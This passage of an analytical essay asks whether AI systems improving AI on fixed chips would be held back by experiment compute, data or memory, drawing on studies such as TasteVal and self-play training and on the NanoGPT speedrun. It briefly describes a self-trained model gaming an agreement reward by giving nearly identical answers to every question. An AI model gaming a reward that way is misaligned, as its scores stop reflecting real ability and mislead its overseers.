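The near-frontier result rests on poor data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much research compute each company had. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, which can't show whether companies cut back on experiments as the price rises. They acknowledge that this could make their estimate "badly wrong".

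The raw-compute result has problems too. If raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. The estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu imply when they describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, which is just low enough for a ceiling to exist, although that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

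### Why the bottleneck may be weak

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply an implausibly low ceiling on how much additional researchers could speed up progress. At −0.4, even trillions of the most intelligent possible researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold on today's chips. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible and doubts one below 30-fold. Such researchers could have much better ideas, run smaller experiments, stop bad experiments early and speed up every piece of code, while factories have few equivalent options. But this is a judgement about researchers nobody has observed, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

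The industrial estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster, which exceeds the ceiling at −0.4 even though the number of researchers stays the same.

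Davidson also expects laboratories to reorganise. A factory can't make good use of many extra workers at once, but over the years it may find methods that need more labour and fewer machines, and long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. In the extreme case, they could work out what a neural network would do by reasoning alone, and so need no experiments. Davidson offers this only as proof that labour can replace compute in principle. It wouldn't help a laboratory with fixed chips, because an AI researcher's reasoning also runs on chips and would do the arithmetic far less efficiently than running the network would.

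Finally, a laboratory may have several ways to improve its AI, and it needs only one that takes few experiments. For example, it could improve the instructions and tools around a model, though Ord doubts that such changes would keep helping for long.

A commenter on Davidson's argument thought the history of the field counts even more strongly against a low ρ. Compute for AI experiments had grown about 100 million times in 13 years, while research labour had grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the two inputs were poor substitutes for each other, one of them should have become a hard limit long ago. The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. That company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be surprising if better researchers stopped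 helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's own staff.

Davidson found this persuasive against the version based on raw compute, but less so against the version based on near-frontier experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments has changed little in a decade, because the compute used in training runs grew about as fast as the compute for experiments. Effective research labour grew perhaps tenfold over that time. With ρ at −0.4, the formula implies that another 1% of labour would now speed up progress by 0.28%, down from 0.5% before that growth. Extra labour would still be useful, which fits what companies do.

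### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Much therefore depends on whether research needs near-frontier experiments. Davidson's note for Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that it does. The first is that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI compute. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers rose quickly over the same years. Gundlach and colleagues also traced most of the measured gain to inventions that save more compute at larger scale, so growing training runs may have kept the measured rate up.

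Davidson's other reason is that researchers might extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. If the example laboratory could learn as much from tests at 0.1% of the main model's size as from tests at 1%, it could increase the number of tests it runs in 100 days from 150 to 1,500. That is a one-time gain unless the tests keep shrinking. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss a risk of relying on small tests. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer and mixture of experts only show their benefits at large scale, so AI researchers limited to small experiments might discard their most valuable idea.

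Better algorithms can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If the laboratory halves the computation needed to reach a given capability, it can run 300 tests at that capability instead of 150, and it can run twice as many AI researchers. K and L then both double, which doubles Y whatever ρ is. The bottleneck disappears, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, as in the simplest model. A commenter pointed out that Whitfill and Wu had assumed a fixed supply of experiments, and they agreed.

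But the laboratory's tests take less compute only if it stops making its main model more capable. If it uses the better algorithm to train a better model with the same 2 million chip-days, a test at 1% of that size still takes 20,000 chip-days, and the laboratory can still run only 150 tests. It has to trade off experiments that use less compute against smarter researchers. Without the reduction for fixed experiment compute, Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r for improvements that only reduce the compute needed to run AI would be between 0.4 and 0.8, which is still too low for progress to speed up.

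Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block a takeoff early on but could well do so later. The formula broadly supports this, although the gap opens sooner than Davidson suggests:

| Rise in labour | Speed-up if ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up if ρ = 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 times | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 20 | 316 |

Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that better algorithms alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

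### A threefold cut in returns

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill show that fixed compute can prevent acceleration even if there is no ceiling. They set ρ to zero but give compute a weight of two thirds instead of one half, so the pace of research is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3). With K fixed, the laboratory needs eight times as much labour to double the pace. The effective returns to research are therefore a third of r, which brings all of their estimates below 1.

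One of those estimates uses growth rates since late 2022. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the algorithmic efficiency of language models tripled each year. With compute weighted at two thirds, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, which makes r about 0.96 before the cut and 0.32 after it.

The weight of two thirds on compute comes from OpenAI's spending. In 2024 it spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% from a broader count that included stock given to staff, and used the average of the two figures. An input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula if markets are perfectly competitive, but the markets for AI chips and top researchers are far from competitive.

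We can also estimate compute's weight from how much researchers would slow down with less of it. One commenter guessed, partly from poll answers, that they would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, which implies a weight of 0.4. With the same growth rates, r is then 1.07 before adjusting for compute's weight and 0.64 after, so progress on fixed chips would still slow down.

Ho and Whitfill think the data behind all such estimates are weak, and would rather run experiments. A company could randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and measure how much each of them discovers. Cutting budgets is a cheap way to imitate a huge workforce, because a team with 1% of its usual compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as a team 100 times larger sharing the usual amount. According to the formula, the team would work at 10% of its normal pace if ρ is 0,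 at 6% if ρ is −0.2 and at 2% if ρ is −1. The trial would have to last long enough for the researchers to change how they work, or it would overstate the bottleneck.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how reliably algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Few organisations can test this fully, because a full test requires enough compute for a frontier training run.

### Choosing better experiments

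A laboratory that can't run more experiments can still choose better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models do this. The model being tested chooses the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one data-centre chip for up to 40 hours.

The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. They published a similar task that isn't in the benchmark. Its goal is to choose the best 500 million tokens for training a small model from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. They recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions as the models, and used the best attempt as the standard for that task.

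Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much from its experiments as the best expert attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score, the model would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks.

The saving is in time on one chip, which isn't quite the same as needing fewer chips. A longer attempt gives the researcher more chances to learn from one result before planning the next experiment, whereas extra chips only allow more experiments at once. If we ignore that difference, we can put the result into the formula by raising K from 1 to 2.3. At ρ = −0.2, a hundredfold rise in labour then makes research about 11 times faster instead of 6, and the ceiling rises from 32 to 74. The ceiling is proportional to K, so a laboratory that kept getting better at choosing experiments would never face a fixed limit.

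Models have quickly become better at choosing experiments. Their efficiency with experiment compute doubled about every 3 months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. It has recently doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same rise that Cunningham and colleagues assumed for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If both figures hold, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would double the number of AI researchers and roughly double what the laboratory learns from each experiment chip. Because both inputs would rise together, the bottleneck would disappear even at ρ = −1.

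Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues had found too weak to sustain itself. If AI directs every experiment and the laboratory spends nothing on human researchers, the loop can sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider likely. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop can sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

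This calculation's weakest assumption is that the recent trend will continue. Before December 2025, efficiency with experiment compute doubled only once every 15.7 points. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would make each experiment chip 22% more useful. The models' final scores have doubled relative to the experts' at a steady rate, about once every 15 months. Recent models mostly reach the experts' results sooner rather than far exceed them.

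The tasks are also easier to score than most research. Every model could check its progress with a fast, accurate score, while researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had seen their scores. But if Opus 5.5 also lost half its efficiency, it would be only slightly ahead of the best expert attempt.

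None of the models invented anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and it found none with a major component that was missing from the literature. The experts' final submissions had no such component either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent something. TasteVal gives good evidence that AI can save chips when it tunes and combines known methods, but almost no evidence about whether it can save them when it searches for an invention like the Transformer.

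Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more thinking can replace experiments. They made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with experiment compute, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The total cost of each attempt rose by 53%, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have to divert computing power from other uses to run the extra reasoning.

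Some people expect this kind of replacement to go much further. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that a researcher with good enough judgement could infer the next design from experiments others had already run, without running any new ones. If each doubling of this judgement took less time than the one before, the result would be a singularity in research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into an existing forecasting model, which they describe as a naive extrapolation, the estimated chance of such a singularity rose from 51% to 88%.

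A researcher can skip an experiment only by predicting its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier ones in the same attempt. Guessing that the score won't change gives an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between training runs prevents the error from falling below about 0.21. The models have closed about half of that gap, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Predictions that accurate would let researchers skip many routine experiments. It is much less clear that a model could predict the result of a new idea, since it would have no similar experiments to learn from.

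### Ege Erdil's current view

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known sceptics of a takeoff on fixed chips. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI with general human-level ability was still three decades away. In November 2026, Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation was by then 2040.

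Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that a feedback loop running on fixed compute and roughly fixed data would, within three years, improve AI by many orders of magnitude. This might fit ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil argued that the evidence is "not sufficient" to justify high confidence in such a loop, but didn't claim that a shortage of experiments rules it out.

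Erdil may be no more sceptical than Davidson. Davidson's 10–40% estimate has no deadline, while Erdil's is lowered by the chance that AI won't be able to take over AI research within three years. If that chance is 50%, Erdil's estimate implies a 20–40% chance of a takeoff once AI can take over the research.

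## Checking whether data or memory runs short

Erdil's estimate was for a loop with fixed compute and roughly fixed data. Skalse expects data, memory and processor time to limit an AI whose algorithms are already close to the best possible. But an AI can write some of its own training data, and better algorithms can do more with the same memory, so a laboratory that can't get more of either may still be able to improve its AI.

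Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three kinds of data shortage. A laboratory may need more data of a kind it already has (quantity), better examples of a skill already in its data (quality), or examples of a skill missing from its data (coverage).

### How much text is left

Quantity is the easiest property of data to measure. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing on trend, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

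A laboratory with a fixed cluster would use up the estimated stock of text more slowly. The training run assumed earlier uses 50 trillion tokens, only a sixth of that stock, with 500 billion parameters in use for each token. To train on twice as much text with the same computation, the laboratory would have to halve the number of parameters in use, and it has no reason to do that unless better algorithms make smaller models good enough.

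Forethought adds that better algorithms reach the same capability with less data as well as less compute, and that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. So the quantity of data probably won't stop a takeoff. Its quality is a bigger worry, because part of the measured progress in algorithms came from better data, and people wrote or selected much of that data.

### Learning from checked answers

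Training a model on its own output can make it better at something it already does occasionally, but can't supply a fact it lacks, such as the height of a mountain, even if it writes a thousand guesses. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of 100. If a program can recognise the correct solution, the laboratory can train the model on that solution and discard the rest. Without such a program, 99% of the training examples would be wrong.

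Mathematics, code and games suit this method because results can be checked with a proof checker, a computer or the rules of the game. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes and solves programming tasks, and a program runs the code to check both the tasks and the answers. The model outperformed similar models that had trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. It had already learned from human text, so the "zero" refers only to this stage of training.

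*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) checks programs with proofs, because running code on a few test cases can miss errors. One model writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do for every permitted input. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A verifier accepts the program only if the proof works. The second model trains on the accepted programs, and the first uses the second's success rates to try to write new specifications of varying difficulty.

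The system started from 274 problems that people had written. The table shows how often the trained model solved a problem on its first attempt, for those problems and for two sets it had not trained on:

| Training | Starting problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new problems, answers checked | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| New problems, answers not checked | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
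| New problems, answers checked | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |

The self-made problems roughly doubled the score on two of the three sets when the check was used, but they didn't help or did harm without it. Alternating between the models also helped. When Wilf and colleagues allowed only 1,000 new problems in total, spreading them over five rounds gave 42.3% on the starting problems, compared with 21.0% for a single round.

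Adding more problems per round has diminishing returns. Raising the number from 4,000 to 32,000 increased the score from 59.5% to 74.3%, so eight times as many problems removed only about a third of the failures.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training for much longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For each problem the model had not yet solved, a copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem for it to practise on. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempts, the model had solved more of the original problems than a model almost 100 times its size.

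That comparison favors the small model, because the large one had four tries at each problem, or about 13,000 in all, and no practice. A more informative comparison is with a copy of the small model that trained only on the original problems. Extrapolation suggests that adding the self-made problems raised the share the small model would eventually solve by 7%, to about 67%, so about a third would remain unsolved even with a perfect checker.

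A proof checker also doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving. Bailey and colleagues had another copy of the model rate each new problem for relevance and clarity. When they removed these ratings, the problems became long and convoluted, and more than 80% of them joined several claims with "or", compared with under 10% of the originals. Removing the ratings produced more solvable problems to train on but slightly worse results.

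### Learning from unchecked answers

When there is no way to check a model's answers, researchers often reward it for giving consistent ones. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. The model's score on separate competition problems peaked at about double its starting value. On two of the three training sets, this matched the result of training on the true answers.

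On the other set, of 17,398 problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Giving 32 identical answers earns the maximum reward, because the reward is based on agreement between them.

*SeRL* (2025) explains why this method stops improving the model even without a collapse. If a model is right 60% of the time on its first attempt and 70% of the time by majority vote, a round of training can at best bring the first attempt up to 70%. Another round helps only if the majority vote has also become more accurate, and in the paper's experiments its accuracy didn't keep improving.

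*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared two families of models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Rewarding a model for confidence made it collapse in every setting. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in models with extra mathematical training.

The same researchers found that a checker can work even when it is often wrong. Some models kept their gains when 70% of the answers in the answer key were wrong, though others got worse at 50%. A likely reason is that a faulty answer key stays the same throughout training, while a majority vote changes with the model, so the model can raise its reward without getting better.

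A model that also writes its own problems can deteriorate quickly. According to *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the R-Zero system checks its problems only by whether its own answers agree. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. A version with more varied problems reached 52.6 and was still improving after five rounds, though that is a short test.

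Another option is to have an AI judge the answers, though *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that the judge's competence limits what the model can learn.

Training on a model's raw output, with no reward or selection, risks model collapse. Rare cases disappear from the output, so the next model isn't trained on them, and each generation produces a narrower range of output. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data stops further gains, but also cites critics who consider many of the worst cases unrealistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable if the training data is entirely synthetic, and that a high enough share of real data prevents it. The example laboratory could avoid collapse by keeping its existing human text in the training data.

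### What laboratories buy instead

AI companies now pay experts to demonstrate skills that public text covers poorly. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Companies also buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a scoring system. The startup Mechanize makes environments in which the AI has to rebuild real software.

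Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, against tens of billions for compute. Spending more doesn't always fix a data shortage. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the AI will read. The work requires expert attackers, and McIntyre says there are only so many to hire and that a laboratory that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

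Experts also can't demonstrate skills that nobody has. Forethought calls this limit the human-quality ceiling and expects progress to slow when AI reaches it, because the AI must then use compute to work out better examples for itself. New techniques require extra compute for a similar reason. Today's models understand the Transformer from a vast number of human tutorials, discussions and programs, and no such material will exist for whatever an AI invents to replace it.

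Forethought argues that these difficulties would delay acceleration but not prevent it, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive doublings of efficiency would have taken 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 9, 7.2 and 5.8 months, and progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

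This depends on the delay staying in proportion. Each doubling in the example takes 0.8 times as long as the last. If human data became less useful with every new technique, and the extra difficulty multiplied the time by a further 1.25 at each step, each doubling would take as long as the last (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and progress would stop accelerating. Forethought would reply that AI will learn to learn from less data before this happens. People can learn from less data, so it is possible, but nobody knows how soon an AI would find the method.

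Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that a shortage of data will slow AI research itself. Much of the skill involved, such as running huge clusters or judging which idea to pursue, exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. According to the article, small delays in collecting such data could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Progress will probably be rapid in mathematics and programming and much slower in skills such as running a company, where results take years and no program can score them. This resembles the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Narrow acceleration could still drive self-improvement if AI research is one of the checkable skills.

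Ideas in AI research can be tested, but the tests take a lot of compute. The example laboratory can finish only 150 convincing ones in 100 days. Checking a proof takes very little compute, so Wilf and colleagues could use 32,000 new problems in a single round. AI research is the skill that matters most to the feedback loop, and a shortage of data for it is largely a shortage of compute for experiments.

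### What the parameters can hold

Memory limits how much knowledge an AI can store in its parameters, how much information it can hold about its current task, and how fast numbers can reach the processor.

To measure the first, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with random birth dates, universities and employers, and trained models on their biographies. They then calculated how many bits it would take to store the facts each model had learned. The models learned about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

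*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can only be memorised. The models had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The figure also depends on the set-up. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter for very small models that had to memorise random labels.

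A model with a trillion parameters can store 250 gigabytes if each parameter holds 2 bits, 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits, and 100 gigabytes at 0.8 bits. If it trained on 50 trillion tokens, 250 gigabytes is 0.04 bits per token, so the model has to keep general patterns and lose nearly all the detail.

Better algorithms can't raise this capacity indefinitely. A parameter stored in 8 bits can't hold more than 8 bits of knowledge, four times what Allen-Zhu and Li measured. They found that cutting the precision to 8 bits didn't reduce the capacity, but cutting it to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

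There may be more to gain from using the capacity well. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk text with one part useful text, with each useful fact appearing 100 times. The models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Adding a marker to the useful text, similar to the site name on a web page, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, a tenfold gain with no extra memory.

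An AI also doesn't have to memorise everything it uses. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. A much smaller model could search the database instead. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, which take up about 27 gigabytes at six bytes per word, a small part of an ordinary disk.

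Searching takes time, and an AI can't look up a connection it has no reason to suspect. The limit on parameters therefore matters more for skills and background understanding than for facts. But this limit is a weak basis for Skalse's argument, because disk space is much cheaper than the fast memory in AI chips.

### Working memory and the speed of memory

While a language model works, it stores numbers for every token it has read or written so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store, called the KV cache, is the model's working memory, and it grows with the length of the task. Suppose the example laboratory's model stores 160,000 numbers per token at 16 bits each. A task of 100,000 tokens then takes 32 gigabytes of memory.

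Suppose also that the model's 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes and that each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory. That leaves 40 gigabytes per chip, enough for one AI researcher.

Memory speed is a separate problem. To produce one token, the chip must read all the parameters and the working memory, 132 gigabytes in total, which takes about 26 milliseconds at 5,000 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic takes only about 0.2 milliseconds on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

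A better algorithm can ease both problems. A reader commented on Interconnects, the newsletter that published Lambert's essay, that Google's TurboQuant method stores these numbers in 3 bits and cuts the memory they need sixfold, with no loss of accuracy. The comment is weak evidence, and going from 16 bits to 3 would save a factor of 5.3 rather than 6, but it illustrates how much memory such a method could save.

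At 3 bits per number, each AI researcher's working memory shrinks from 32 gigabytes to 6, so six researchers fit on a chip. The chip now reads 136 gigabytes at each step, which takes about 27 milliseconds, but it reads the parameters once for all six researchers and produces a token for each. The laboratory can therefore run 60,000 researchers instead of 10,000 on the same chips, each at almost the same speed as before.

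This is self-improvement under a memory limit, and it also has a ceiling. Even if working memory took no space, the chip would need 20 milliseconds to read the parameters, and in that time it could do the arithmetic for only about 100 researchers.

### A test for the example laboratory

To find out which input is running short, the laboratory can double one input, hold the others fixed and measure how much capability rises. This gives a rough estimate of the elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues use. The laboratory can't double its 30,000 experiment chips, but it can lend extra chips to one small team for 100 days and compare that team with the others.

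The results might look like this, in points on a capability index. The numbers are invented.

| Input doubled | Skills a program can check | Other skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI researchers | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Experiment chips | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Expert-built practice tasks | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Memory per chip | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Here a shortage of experiment chips limits progress in checkable skills, while a shortage of expert-built tasks limits progress in the others. A single average score would hide this difference. Experiment chips would score higher, at 1.65 points compared with 1.25 for expert-built tasks, and the laboratory might conclude that it should put all its resources into experiments.

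A small gain from doubling an input doesn't prove that the laboratory has plenty of it. If AI researchers and experiments can't replace each other, doubling either one alone may not speed up research at all, even though doubling both doubles the pace. So the laboratory should also test inputs in pairs. It should repeat the tests after every large improvement, because a method that fits six AI researchers on a chip leaves each of them with a sixth as many chips for experiments.

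## Reading the evidence from AI that improves AI

An outsider who can't run such tests has to rely on cases where AI has already improved AI. These cases are hard to compare because the fixed resource may be one program's running time in one and a company's chips in another.

### Programs that edit themselves

For his 1984 doctorate, Mike Perry wrote a program that was supposed to make itself more intelligent. It ran as two identical copies. The first changed the rules of thumb that the second used on problems such as the travelling salesman problem, then measured how well the second did in a fixed amount of time. If the second did better, it replaced the first and the next round began. Perry hoped for exponential growth, but the process stopped after two or three rounds, when the improved program could find no further improvements.

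The program could make only a few kinds of change, so it may have used them up, like Yampolskiy's imaginary code optimiser. Another possible reason is that each improvement made the program more complicated. If a change makes a program 10% better at finding improvements but 20% harder to improve, the next round takes longer than the last. This is the comparison between λ and β in Jones's equation.

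The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, including its tools for viewing and editing files, but never changes its underlying language model. It keeps its earlier versions and can build on any of them, so unlike Perry's program, it can back out of a dead end. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

That is a large gain from one fixed model, and the improved agents did write the later changes. But the model supplies most of the ability, and the agent can't retrain it. Ord doubts that changes to the tools around a model would keep helping for long, and that doubt applies here. The benchmark also couldn't show a very large gain, because a score of 50% can at most double.

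### What a 1% saving pays for

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that score well. It made a matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so by Amdahl's law, no speedup of the routine could save more than that.

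At the example laboratory, training the main model takes 2 million chip-days, so a 1% saving frees 20,000 chip-days, enough for one more convincing test. The laboratory already runs 150 of these tests every 100 days. If it needs all 150 to find one such saving, that saving provides less than 1% of the compute needed to find the next one. The rest comes from the laboratory's existing compute budget.

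At a compounding saving of 1% per round, it takes 69 rounds to double efficiency. If every round takes a month, the doubling takes 69 months. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the first round still takes a month, but feedback makes each later round about 0.2% shorter than the one before. Growth then accelerates, but the doubling still takes 64 months, only about five months sooner than without the feedback.

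A 1% gain every day, by contrast, would double efficiency in ten weeks. So to judge a report of a 1% saving, we need to know how long it took to find, how much computation the search used, and whether the next saving came sooner on the same budget.

### A speed contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to about the same loss as GPT-2, as fast as possible, on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports a record of 6.7 seconds, set in October 2026, which is about 400 times faster. The table breaks down this gain using Brunborg's list of records.

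| Records | Training time | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 17, to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 214 seconds | 12.6 |
| Next 74 | 214 to 67.6 seconds | 3.2 |
| Next record | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1.7 |
| Latest record | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 6.0 |

About three quarters of the 74 records in the second row cut the time by less than 2% each. The next two records made training ten times faster, though anyone judging by the earlier ones would have concluded that the large gains were over. A long run of small gains is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is close to the best possible.

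The latest record came from using the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence of words in a large body of text. During training, the model gets the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. This adds no hardware under the rules for a fixed cluster, but it does add data, because the table covers 37 billion tokens, including passages that the model probably never trains on.

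The hints might also help a frontier model much less, because it has already learned many common phrases. And looking up the next word in a quotation lowers the loss but doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

The contest fixes the chips for the final training run, but not the resources people use to find improvements. By March 2026, 36 contributors had submitted the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. METR (2026) attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing ideas, and 1.6 to inventions. Much of the gain therefore came from research that other people had already done on other computers.

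Four of those 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. In Brunborg's list, these four cut the time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, or 3.8% together. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. None of the four contributed a deep new idea, but as METR points out, neither did most recent human entries. The records don't show failed attempts, how much computation the agents used or how much direction people gave them.

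According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR estimated the human effort behind the records from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's assessment. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, doubling the speed takes about 1,100 hours. The average is a poor guide to any one idea, though, because the latest record alone equaled about 180 successive 1% gains.

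### AI agents working alone

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether AI agents could reproduce improvements people had already made in this contest, and the agents struggled even with detailed hints. A year later, agents were finding improvements on their own. Andrej Karpathy's program autoresearch, for example, sped up the training of nanochat, the small model in Byrnes's breakdown.

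The most detailed results come from *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect. The company's agents worked on a version of the speedrun where the goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. They could change only the optimiser, the starting values and a few other settings. One agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 and another based on GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours.

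Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* reports that the best public record was 3,225 steps when the two agents started. Both got below 3,035 in the second version of the experiment, and in the third the Claude agent reached 2,930, ahead of a new human record of 2,990. PulseAugur's *AI agents set new records in nanoGPT training speedrun*, a machine-written summary, says the agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed to see human records to keep improving, which would mean that part of the later gain came from people.

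The agents cut the number of steps by 9%. An average run took about 1.4 chip-hours, so this saves about 0.13 chip-hours per run, and it would take more than 100,000 runs to recover the 14,000 chip-hours (about 580 chip-days) spent finding the improvement. If the same 9% saving carried over to the example laboratory's main model, it would free 180,000 chip-days from a single training run. Whether this kind of research can save more computing time than it uses on a fixed set of chips depends almost entirely on whether small-scale results carry over to large models.

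Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger experiment, with 153 runs by 18 models, each run using eight chips. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's best result after 24 hours and at the end, along with the share of the gap to the human record that the model closed. These shares imply that the agents started at about 3,290 steps and that the human record was about 2,600. The table shows how quickly four of the leading models improved.

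| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Steps saved on first day | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
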